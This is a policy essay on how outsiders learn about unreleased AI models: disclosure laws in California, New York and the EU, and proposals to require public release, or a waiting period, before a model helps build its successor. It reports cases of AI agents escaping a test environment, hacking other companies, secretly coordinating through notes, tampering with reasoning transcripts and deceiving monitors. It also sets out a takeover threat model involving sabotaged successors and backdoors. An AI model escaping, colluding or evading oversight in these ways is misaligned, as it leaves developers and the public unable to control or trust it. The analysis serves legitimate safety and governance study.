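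But a proof is evidence of the best that a model can do in one subject. The company decides what to publish and when, and readers don't see the failed attempts. They also can't tell from a correct proof whether the model deceived its supervisors or tried to leave its test environment while producing it. Ability in mathematics is also an imperfect guide to ability in AI research, where a good idea may take weeks of experiments to confirm. Outsiders can learn from these results that a company's internal models are much stronger than its public ones, but very little about how safely it uses them.

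### The Hugging Face incident

Outsiders learn about the dangers of internal models largely from incidents. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers were unreleased OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

Outsiders learned about the attack in stages. Fortune reported on July 21 that OpenAI had acknowledged its models were responsible, and on July 29 that the models had breached a second company. On August 6 it reported that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, more than five weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test, and its monitoring had failed to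 flag what the agents were doing.

Outside investigators published their findings on the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, confirmed that the agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days. According to Reed's *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation* (2026), the work lasted only six days and covered more than a thousand transcripts from an incident that involved tens of thousands of agents. Investigators used AI tools to review the agents' records, and Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that those tools were "super, super unreliable." His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and modify the transcripts of their reasoning.

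Outsiders still learned much more from the investigation than they usually do. They learned that agents could work together against their instructions for months without the company noticing, and that a model could hack other companies before anyone had decided to release it. They could not have learned this from public use of ChatGPT, however many people used it, because the agents were running in an internal test with safeguards switched off. Premise 1 is weaker here than the February example suggests, because public use only shows people how the public version of a model behaves under its own restrictions.

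OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to review its old evaluations, where it found the three hacks described earlier, which it had missed at the time. The public learned of them at the end of July. Anthropic might not have done this review if OpenAI's incident had stayed secret.

However, incidents are a poor way to learn about internal models in general, because outsiders tend to hear about the ones that harm someone outside the developer. Hugging Face could report an attack on its own systems, but if the agents had corrupted only OpenAI's experiments, there would have been no outside victim to report it. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

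### Safeguards on internal use

Alan Chan and Manning warned on September 29 that it was not unusual for a model to run without safeguards, as one did in the Hugging Face test. At a briefing in Washington, Chan told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" before staff use them, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." He said this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents but did not name any. Anthropic had already acknowledged that Claude was running without the monitoring and classifiers used in its public versions when it hacked three companies.

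Chan's most important point is that, judging from the incidents, the tests companies publish may not have been representative of where the model was used. Chan and Manning did not say how often staff use a model without its public safeguards, and incidents at two companies cannot establish that they usually do. But the incidents support the concern that a public version's safety record is weak evidence about the internal version's safety.

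The Future of Life Institute sent a questionnaire about internal rules to OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the answers varied widely. One company had completed its outside safety tests before broad internal deployment and another only afterwards. A third had finished the tests for some risks beforehand, including scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) and cyberattacks. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for a public release. Two restricted use of "helpful-only" models to staff with a legitimate research need.

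OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. It believed that models that had reached a "Critical" level of capability, or were expected to, would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it released them. It had no such model at the time, but in August 2026, according to Axios, it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

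The survey shows that the companies had no common standard for internal use, which outsiders could not have learned from the models themselves. It cannot show whether the companies followed their own rules, because each company reports its own answers and nobody visits to check them.

### Employees who speak out

Employees can tell outsiders what a company has chosen not to publish. The November Axios report about fears at Anthropic and OpenAI is the clearest example, and Sottiaux's remark about the competitive advantage of GPT-6 Astra is a more casual one. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also warned, in a paper led by Alan Chan, that AI could soon speed up its own development.

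Outsiders find it hard to know how seriously to take AI company employees' claims about progress. Mowshowitz thought that METR's finding about Anthropic's pace should have surprised nobody, because people inside the companies had been saying openly for some time that progress was speeding up alarmingly. Yet it surprised many observers, including METR's own staff. Their caution was understandable, because employees of an AI company benefit when others believe its technology is powerful, and Anthropic's staff had already given implausibly high estimates of their own productivity. When employees cannot share the data, listeners have few ways to tell a well-founded warning from an exaggerated one.

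### Evidence and verdicts

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra worked at METR but was giving her own views. Much of the debate had been about whether evaluators could verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this focus is premature because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She argues that investigators should act more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for evidence.

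Publishing the evidence would help the companies themselves. Researchers read other companies' papers and risk reports to learn how those companies monitor models or train them to behave, but rarely find enough detail to copy a method. Private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult, so publication is the main way they learn from one another. Anthropic, for example, found its own three hacks in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure.

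Scientists outside the industry could also help set safety standards. They would suffer if people lost control of AI, but they have much less to gain than employees do from moving fast, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Cotra adds that readers could also judge whether an evaluator's investigation was rigorous or friendly, which they can't do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

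Cotra acknowledges that the Hugging Face investigators, of whom she was one, described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code. Even so, she thinks a careful reader's interpretation of their report is "about as good as mine." Outsiders cannot interpret METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed as well as METR can, because it is heavily redacted.

Anthropic replies that details help rivals, which is also its stated reason for the redactions. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing what makes Anthropic's research fast could increase the danger. Cotra's own observation that companies learn from one another's publications applies to methods for training stronger models as well as methods for controlling them.

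Companies have a much stronger competitive reason to withhold some kinds of evidence than others. A description of a new training method could save a competitor months of work, but a transcript of an agent breaking the rules, or an account of why the monitoring missed it, is unlikely to. Companies could therefore publish most of what outsiders need to know about incidents and safeguards while keeping their training methods secret.

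The factor of 2 is safer to disclose, because a rival would learn almost nothing about how to train a model from knowing that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, or that the company was unsure which side of the threshold it was on. Anthropic let METR publish the figure of 1.97 in November. The number was older by then and perhaps less sensitive, but Anthropic could have given readers a range in August instead of "not yet."

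## What the law requires companies to report about internal use

Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from companies that chose to disclose it, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require some disclosure. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both explicitly cover internal use, but whether the EU's AI Act does too is unsettled. All three laws require a separate report when a company releases a model. Most of what the company must report before then goes to a government office in confidence.

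### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company deploys a model when it gives a third party access, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A limited release such as Project Glasswing therefore counts as deployment, but internal use does not.

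A company that deploys a new model must publish a transparency report. Separately, companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and tells the office about in writing.

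At the pace of 2026, a model can be released publicly before the three-month summary covering its internal use is due. If the public gets a model ten weeks after the company's staff do, this will happen with any model that staff start using in the first three weeks of a quarter. The summaries also only have to cover "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack or an escape from its developer's control. Companies do not have to report how much a model speeds up AI research, so a company could send every summary on time without telling the state that its research had doubled in speed.

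Companies must report a "critical safety incident" sooner, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents on the law's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done, but accounts describe no injuries. California law would therefore have required a report only if the deception was serious enough, which OpenAI would be the first to judge.

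SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the concern. These provisions do not cover employees who talk to journalists, as those in Mills's Axios report did.

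Only the attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum penalty for each is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that made New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act much more like SB 53. The law firm Cooley compares the versions in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments removed the original's requirement for a yearly independent audit, its ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

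New York's law is still stricter than California's in some respects. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Senate, 2026). The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, must approve any alternative to the three-month schedule. Large developers have to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can also add reporting requirements, so it could require companies to report on research speed without a new law.

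Audits may return through a New York bill from May 2026, which would require third parties to verify developers' compliance. The bill had gone to committee, according to Smith Moses (2026), a site that tracks legislation. At the federal level, however, the White House was urging Congress in March to override state AI laws. Cooley notes that both state laws stand unless Congress or the courts act.

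### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) says that whether the Act covers models that never leave the company "remains an open question". The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it refers to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. But one of its recitals (explanatory passages) treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think the recital would cover most internal models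 that do real work, because companies usually connect them to tools and internal systems.

A company could object that the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a release. Kwon and Casper reply that using AI to speed up development of a commercial model is product development, so the scientific exemption should not apply. Their reading seems more natural, but it is untested.

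Companies can comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign this part must adopt a framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and notify the EU's AI Office of it. The framework is a high-level description, but it must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. This could give the AI Office early warning of internal progress.

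The company must give the AI Office a much more detailed Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. California's law doesn't require companies to report this kind of research use. The deadline depends on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market, which is unsettled. If it does, the report is due when staff start using the model. Otherwise, the AI Office receives it months later, or never if the company keeps the model internal.

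The code also defines reportable incidents more broadly than California does. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition much more easily than California's.

| Duty | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: framework | Being a large frontier developer | How the company manages risk, including from internal use | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | The public | The framework, with redactions |
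| California and New York: transparency report | Giving a third party access to a new model | Intended uses and summaries of risk assessments | By the time of deployment | The public | The report, with redactions |
| California: internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or a schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
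| New York: internal-use summary | Same as California | Same as California | Every three months, or a schedule the regulator accepts | Department of Financial Services office | Nothing required |
| California: incident report | Critical safety incident | Short description, and whether internal use was involved | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Yearly anonymised information from 2027 |
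| New York: incident report | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Department of Financial Services office; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Yearly anonymised information from 2028 |
| EU code: framework | Developing a model with systemic risk | High-level account of risk management | At least two weeks before market placement | AI Office | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
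| EU code: Model Report | Placing a model on the market | Detailed risk assessment and the model's uses, including in AI development | By market placement, with up to 15 business days' grace | AI Office | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| EU code: incident report | Serious incident involving the model | Causes, harm and response | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing required |

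### Where internal models escape the rules

In their January 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these regimes: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with changing systems, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

Both state laws require a company's framework to explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. Using a model to design its successor is one of the most important uses, but a company could argue that this was not extensive if only a closed team of twenty researchers did it.

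Kwon and Casper illustrate how assessments become outdated with a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its capabilities may be very different. If the company considers each change minor, it owes no new disclosure until the next quarterly summary. Public products change in more distinct steps because customers want stable versions, and those steps give regulators natural points for a new assessment.

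The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and the bill would enforce its requirements by banning the model's release. So a company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials finding out, unless an employee told them. Regulators of other dangerous technologies get involved before there is a product. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

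Under New York's registration rule, officials would know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. Neither state requires companies to provide the underlying test data or has an independent way to check a summary.

The revenue threshold could also exempt a well-funded company that sold nothing and kept all its models internal, since it might have no revenue. Unless it had a large affiliate, neither state would require it to produce a framework or quarterly summaries, however capable its models were.

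### What a useful report would contain

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a standard for reports on internal use that would satisfy all three regimes and go beyond the legal minimum. Each report would cover the dangers of a model acting on its own and of an employee abusing access to a model. For each danger, the company would use evidence about means, motive and opportunity to argue that internal use is acceptably safe.

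Evidence about a model's means includes how much of the company's real software work it can do and whether it can hide its reasoning. Evidence about motive includes any misbehaviour during real work, and tests that give the model a chance to misbehave when it appears to be unmonitored. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on whether monitoring would catch misbehaviour. The institute's researchers expect arguments that a model lacks the means to weaken as models improve. They think motive will probably matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because models can pretend to be aligned.

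The proposed report also covers AI research directly. A company would report how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, and how its spending on AI for research compares with researchers' salaries. If it used staff surveys, it would pay attention to how questions were worded and who was asked. METR criticised Anthropic's February survey for similar reasons. The company would also include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain why any evidence was missing. The public would get a redacted summary, while the section on employees would stay confidential because details of a company's defences could help someone get past them.

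The institute's standard would also require earlier reports. A company would have to report on a model that posed more risk than anything it had released, whether because the model was more capable, had fewer safeguards or came from a training method that made misalignment harder to rule out. If the added risk undermined the company's existing safety argument, an update would be due within 14 days. Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, so a report would have been due by March 10, four weeks before the public announcement. Quarterly reports would cover smaller changes that added up.

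The company would still be writing its own safety argument. Better reports would give regulators more to question, but regulators would need access or outside evaluators to check the company's answers.

### Whether release duties widen the gap

Eli Lifland, a forecaster of AI progress, argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that rules tied to release could do more harm than good. If a company must complete evaluations and reports before a release but its staff can use the model in the meantime, the rules delay public access without delaying research. He says laws such as the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could have this effect. He also worries about proposals to make developers liable for harm, because internal use causes little direct harm and liability would mostly discourage release. At Anthropic's recent pace, each month of extra delay would add about 2.4 AECI points to a gap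 that averages 5. Lifland is far from confident that such policies are harmful overall.

A defender of these laws can reply that they also build the capacity to oversee internal use, because companies learn to produce risk assessments and regulators learn to read them. Kwon and Casper argue that lawmakers could then extend requirements for released models to comparable internal ones without creating a new system.

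The duties in the table give only limited support to Lifland's view in the United States. A company can publish its transparency report on the day of release, and the system cards that large developers already publish satisfy the requirement, so the extra delay is probably small. The RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky models, the part of the act most likely to delay a release, was removed in March. The long delays of 2026 came from Anthropic's caution over Mythos and from federal intervention over Fable and GPT-5.6.

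The argument fits the EU better. Companies that follow the code must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. The code recommends 20 business days for most outside evaluations, which adds about four weeks if a company starts them only when the model is otherwise ready. The company can avoid most of this delay by running the evaluations earlier, but staff may well be using the model during that time. The grace period for Model Reports also reduces the delay, though the company must send an interim report.

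The reply about capacity is more convincing in California and New York than in the EU. Both states require summaries and incident reports on internal use whether or not the company ever releases the model, so officials have a reporting process they can expand. In the EU, officials may not receive the most detailed document until the company releases the model. Capacity also requires staff, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

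The standard proposed by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy avoids much of the problem Lifland raises, because the extra work begins when an internal model becomes riskier than the company's public ones. A company that keeps this gap in risk small has less to report. But a company could release a dangerous model to escape the extra work, so the trigger works only alongside safeguards on release. Lifland's recommendation is compatible with such safeguards, since he only opposes delaying public release when development and internal use continue at full speed.

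### What governments and the public would know

Even with full compliance, the public would learn little about particular internal models. California and New York both exempt internal-use summaries from their public records laws. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may see them. New York's office may share them with other government bodies, and its yearly report can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. One reason for the secrecy is that a detailed account of a model's weaknesses or a company's security could help attackers and rivals.

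A government that knows about a dangerous internal model could help keep the stakes low, as premise 4 requires, only if it can act. Neither state law lets officials stop internal use. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but this helps only if the framework contains strict commitments. Premise 5, that lessons can still change what comes next, also depends on timing. Companies submit summaries every three months and release models roughly every ten weeks, so officials may be reading about one model while staff are already using the next.

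Public knowledge matters more for premises 2 and 3. If companies published capability scores for their internal models, people could see whether those premises held and prepare for a large jump, although disclosure alone would not bring the released model closer to the strongest one in use or make each step smaller. Officials with a confidential summary can prepare their own agencies, but schools, employers and the people who maintain software have to do much of the adapting themselves. Public knowledge could also support premise 5 by giving voters and customers a reason to demand changes before the next model arrives.

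Neither kind of knowledge can replace the public use that premise 1 is about, but incident reports can at least describe what a model did during real work.

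## Whether a model should be released before it helps build its successor

California and New York require companies to report on internal use, but neither state stops a company from using an unreleased model to build its next one. In late 2026, several writers proposed requiring companies to release a model before using it to develop a better one. Patel published the most detailed version on December 2. Under his proposal, a model could not help build its successor until it had been publicly available for at least 90 days.

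Brinton had proposed a simpler rule a week earlier, that companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research. Lifland more cautiously recommends, in a footnote to *Beware delaying public deployment*, releasing first at least when a model can automate all or nearly all of AI R&D.

Patel's rule would stop a company from using a model to build the next one while keeping that model from everyone else. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI R&D only if the public also had Fable. A company would not have to release everything it trains. It could take its time over classifiers and other safeguards, and the public version could even refuse to help with frontier AI research.

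### The argument step by step

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Building its own successor is the riskiest use of a model.
2. The problems a company has to solve before releasing a model safely are a subset of those it has to solve before using the model this way.
3. So a model that is unfit for release is also unfit to build its successor.

Lifland supports the first premise with a simplified account of how an AI could take over the world, either for its own ends or for a small group of people. A company uses one AI internally to develop a stronger one, then releases the stronger one, which takes over if it has the desire and the ability. Safeguards at release may not be enough to prevent this, because the first AI helped determine the goals of the second, and by the time the second exists it may be too late to intervene. The second AI could appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre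 the people trying to contain it, or escape, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. Patel adds that a misaligned model could poison its successors' training data or leave backdoors in their sandboxes.

How well this premise fits current models depends on how much they do without supervision. METR found in October that AI still needed human help to contribute much to the most important parts of training, and people who check a model's work can catch some sabotage. Lifland also notes that an AI would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a public release. So for the models of 2026, the premise is mostly a forecast. It may come true soon, because Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks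 a speed limit*.

Even if both premises are true, they imply only that a model must be fit for release before it helps build its successor. A company could declare a model fit without releasing it, so Patel's requirement of 90 days of public use needs its own justification. Patel argues that release would help developers improve alignment, alert the public and governments, keep power from concentrating in the leading company, and weaken the race between companies. Brinton similarly argues that the release lag hides progress from the public and intensifies the race.

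### Hostile users and trusted staff

The second premise is false if taken literally. A public model has to withstand strangers who repeatedly try to jailbreak it, or get around its safety training. Most users of an internal model are known employees with no wish to build a weapon. A model could be honest and well aligned but too easy for a determined stranger to misuse. It would then be unfit for release but perhaps fit for research.

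A riskier activity does not always need every safeguard that a less risky one needs. Surgery is more dangerous than selling medicines, but an operating theatre does not need a pharmacy's checks for forged prescriptions.

Anthropic's current policy tests the premise. According to Constantin, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. But its standing rule requires a wait of only 14 days after training before a model can be used for research. A model could therefore help build its successor from the fifteenth day, even if weak classifiers kept it unreleased for months. Patel's argument implies that this is a mistake, but Anthropic's position is consistent if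 the only problem with the model is that strangers could misuse it.

The contrast between strangers and staff is less sharp than it looks, though. An employee can turn malicious or have their account stolen. More importantly, much of what an internal model reads comes from other AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had passed notes to one another for months. If a stranger can talk a model into breaking its rules, another agent may be able to as well, so resistance to jailbreaks is useful inside a company too. The company can at least record and restrict what its agents send one another, which is much harder to do with the public.

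### How far the monitoring argument reaches

Patel answers that if a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch a group of rogue agents in the company's data centre. He compares withholding such a model from the public while using it for research to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby.

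This argument is a good reply to the employees in Mills's report who consider the strongest internal models too unsafe to release. They described models that game their rewards, reveal less of their reasoning and give human monitors false explanations for their behavior. These faults are in the models themselves, so they would also be present when the models are used for research, where a deceptive model could do more lasting damage. Patel's conclusion holds if a company withholds a model for these reasons.

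This argument is less convincing when the concern is misuse. A misuse classifier looks for dangerous content that a person is trying to disguise, and a well-aligned model helps by refusing most such requests. A monitor for rogue agents has to find sabotage that the model itself has disguised as ordinary code. The tasks are different enough that failure at one is only modest evidence of failure at the other.

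A company can also tolerate a much higher rate of false alarms in-house. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless activity. It would interrupt about a million conversations a day on a public service that handles 100 million, so the company would have to make it less sensitive and let more real misuse through. If the company ran 100,000 internal tasks a day, the same monitor would produce about a thousand false alarms, which staff could review with the help of other AI systems. A monitor that is too crude for a public service might therefore still be adequate in-house.

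Internal use can still be unsafe. Detecting a deceptive model is probably the harder problem, and it gets harder as models improve. A company that withholds a model only because of misuse still has to show separately that the model is safe to use for research. The subset premise therefore holds when the company doubts the model's alignment or its own ability to detect deception, but not when it is worried only about misuse. The company's reason for withholding a model matters a great deal, but outsiders usually can't verify it.

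AdamYedidia restates Patel's argument without the subset premise, saying that a company should take the lower-stakes risk with a model before the higher-stakes one. This version depends on release being the smaller risk, which is plausible for most models but much less obvious for one that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

### Rivals and the limits of recalling a model

Releasing a model helps competitors, who can use it for research or distil it. Lifland thinks this would bring dangerous AI sooner and shrink the leading company's advantage. He currently guesses that the benefits of release outweigh these harms.

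Patel proposes that the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals cannot use it to get ahead while American companies wait out their 90 days. The refusals would be hard to enforce, because much AI research is ordinary programming and a rival could ask for help with one harmless-looking piece at a time. They would also do little to prevent distillation, since a rival can copy a model's general abilities without mentioning AI research.

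The remedy also means people would learn less. Skill at AI research is the ability that matters most for building a successor, and the public could not see it in a version that refuses to use it. Independent safety researchers might run into the same refusals. Anthropic could give trusted outsiders an unrestricted version, but Lifland guesses that limited releases miss most of the benefits of public ones.

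Release is only partly reversible. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own servers. Fable went offline three days after its release. But a company cannot take back the answers people already have or the outputs rivals have collected.

Internal use is hard to reverse too. If a model has written training code, chosen data and helped design experiments, its influence continues in the successor even after the company stops using the model. The company could discard the successor and start again, but only if it noticed the problem, and a flaw the model had deliberately hidden would be hard to find. This favours releasing first when the main worry is misalignment, but if someone could build a weapon after a few days' conversation with the model, the irreversible harm comes from release.

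### What 90 quiet days would show

According to AdamYedidia, Patel seems to think that 90 days of public release with nothing going wrong would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use in building its successor. AdamYedidia doubts this, but finds the rest of Patel's essay persuasive.

The doubt is reasonable. Public use does provide a huge number of trials, which helps with rare failures. If a model goes through n independent runs without a failure, there is a simple approximate limit, at 95% confidence, on the chance of failure in each run:

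chance of failure per run < 3 / n

After 100 million uneventful conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100 million. But this limit applies only to failures the model had a chance to commit in those conversations. A model helping a student with an essay has no opportunity to tamper with its successor's training data. Public use provides almost no trials for that kind of failure, so 90 days of it would barely lower the limit.

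Deception weakens the evidence further, because a model could behave well for the 90 days to gain access to something more important. Lifland also worries that a model capable of taking over may be capable of appearing safe. Public use could still catch less careful or less capable models.

Problems found during the 90 days would be much more informative. If users found that the model lied about its work or tried to get around restrictions, the company would have a strong reason to keep it away from AI R&D. The waiting period would therefore be better at ruling out a bad model than at showing that a model is safe. It would also give outside researchers time to run experiments that take longer than the ten business days METR had with recent Claude models.

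The rule would need to specify how similar the public and internal versions must be. If the public has Fable with its classifiers and staff use Mythos without them, part of Fable's good record may be due to the classifiers. The rule would also need to set a minimum level of real public access, because otherwise a company could charge a price that almost nobody would pay and still count the days as public release.

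### The spread of dangerous capabilities

Lifland is least sure about misuse. In the summer of 2026 he considered the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos quite low and tentatively thought that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. When a future model first carries a real risk of catastrophic misuse, he thinks delaying its release will probably reduce the danger in the short term. The effect over the next one to five years is less clear, because release also helps people understand the risks and lets more defenders prepare. He thinks delay is probably harmful in the longer run, but he does not consider the case conclusive.

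His long-run view depends on where the greatest danger comes from. If it comes from technologies that a future superintelligence develops, today's defences against viruses and hackers matter less than how well society handles the whole transition, and a better-informed society should handle it better. Someone who expects the main danger to be a pandemic in 2027 would weigh delay differently.

Lifland raises two other doubts about his own position. Companies might learn more about a model's alignment by using it internally, although he would rather they tried it first in lower-stakes work than AI R&D. Delaying public release could also be a useful political step towards delaying internal use. He accepts that this may be true but asks people who believe it to say so openly. He describes the post as less polished than usual and says he could easily change his mind.

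Withholding models also leaves their power with few people. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated. Releasing models only partly counters this, because few people can afford to run a model on the scale that its developer can.

Under Patel's rule, a model that was permanently too dangerous to release could never help build its successor. If the best available safeguards could not stop strangers from making weapons with it, every company under the rule would have to keep using older models for research until the safeguards improved. The quality of misuse safeguards would therefore limit AI progress. People who want AI development to slow down may welcome this, but misuse safeguards would be an odd basis for setting its pace if the main fear is misalignment.

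Under the rule, delaying a release would also slow the company's research. At present, a company that spends another month on classifiers loses a month of sales but can continue its research with the new model. The rule would therefore give it a strong reason to put its best engineers on safeguards, but an equally strong reason to declare the safeguards good enough too early, so somebody outside the company would have to check them.

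### Amodei's waiting period

Patel presented his rule as an amendment to a proposal from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government control over the pace of frontier development. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either the training or the internal use.

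The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei wants to draw the line somewhere between AI that writes data-filtering code, which companies have used for years, and AI that builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, which he considers too dangerous for any company to attempt.

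Amodei's waiting period would not require a release. A company could spend it testing the model, selling it, or keeping it on a server. Patel's amendment sets the wait at 90 days, the upper end of Amodei's range, and requires that the public be using the model throughout. The wait would also start at release instead of at the end of training, so any time the company spent preparing the release would be added to the 90 days.

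Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as an experiment in which the company, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, will not use it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Under this wording, staff can still use the model for safety research and other work during those two weeks. Amodei said the wait might grow longer, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

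Fourteen days is about half the time the EU's code of practice recommends for most outside evaluations. That is enough for a quick check but not for a study that requires designing new tests.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next models by six weeks or more, from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Constantin reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those changes could do more for safety than the two-week wait, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they do.

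### Why 60 days would buy only about four months

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated how long these waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

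The effect is small because research does not stop during the wait. Staff carry on with the best model that has already finished its own waiting period, which is only slightly weaker. A simple calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, shows how this works. If the older model multiplies the speed of research by s₁ and the newer one by s₂, a wait of D days costs roughly:

time lost = D × (1 − s₁ / s₂)

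If the older model doubles the speed of research and the newer one multiplies it by 2.4, a 60-day wait delays research by 10 days. If the newer one multiplies it by 4, the delay is 30 days. These delays add up over successive models, and they grow if each model is a bigger improvement on the last or if companies build new models before the waiting periods for earlier ones end, because staff then fall several models behind. Anthropic's recent Opus models came out about ten weeks apart, so a 90-day wait would already be longer than the gap between them.

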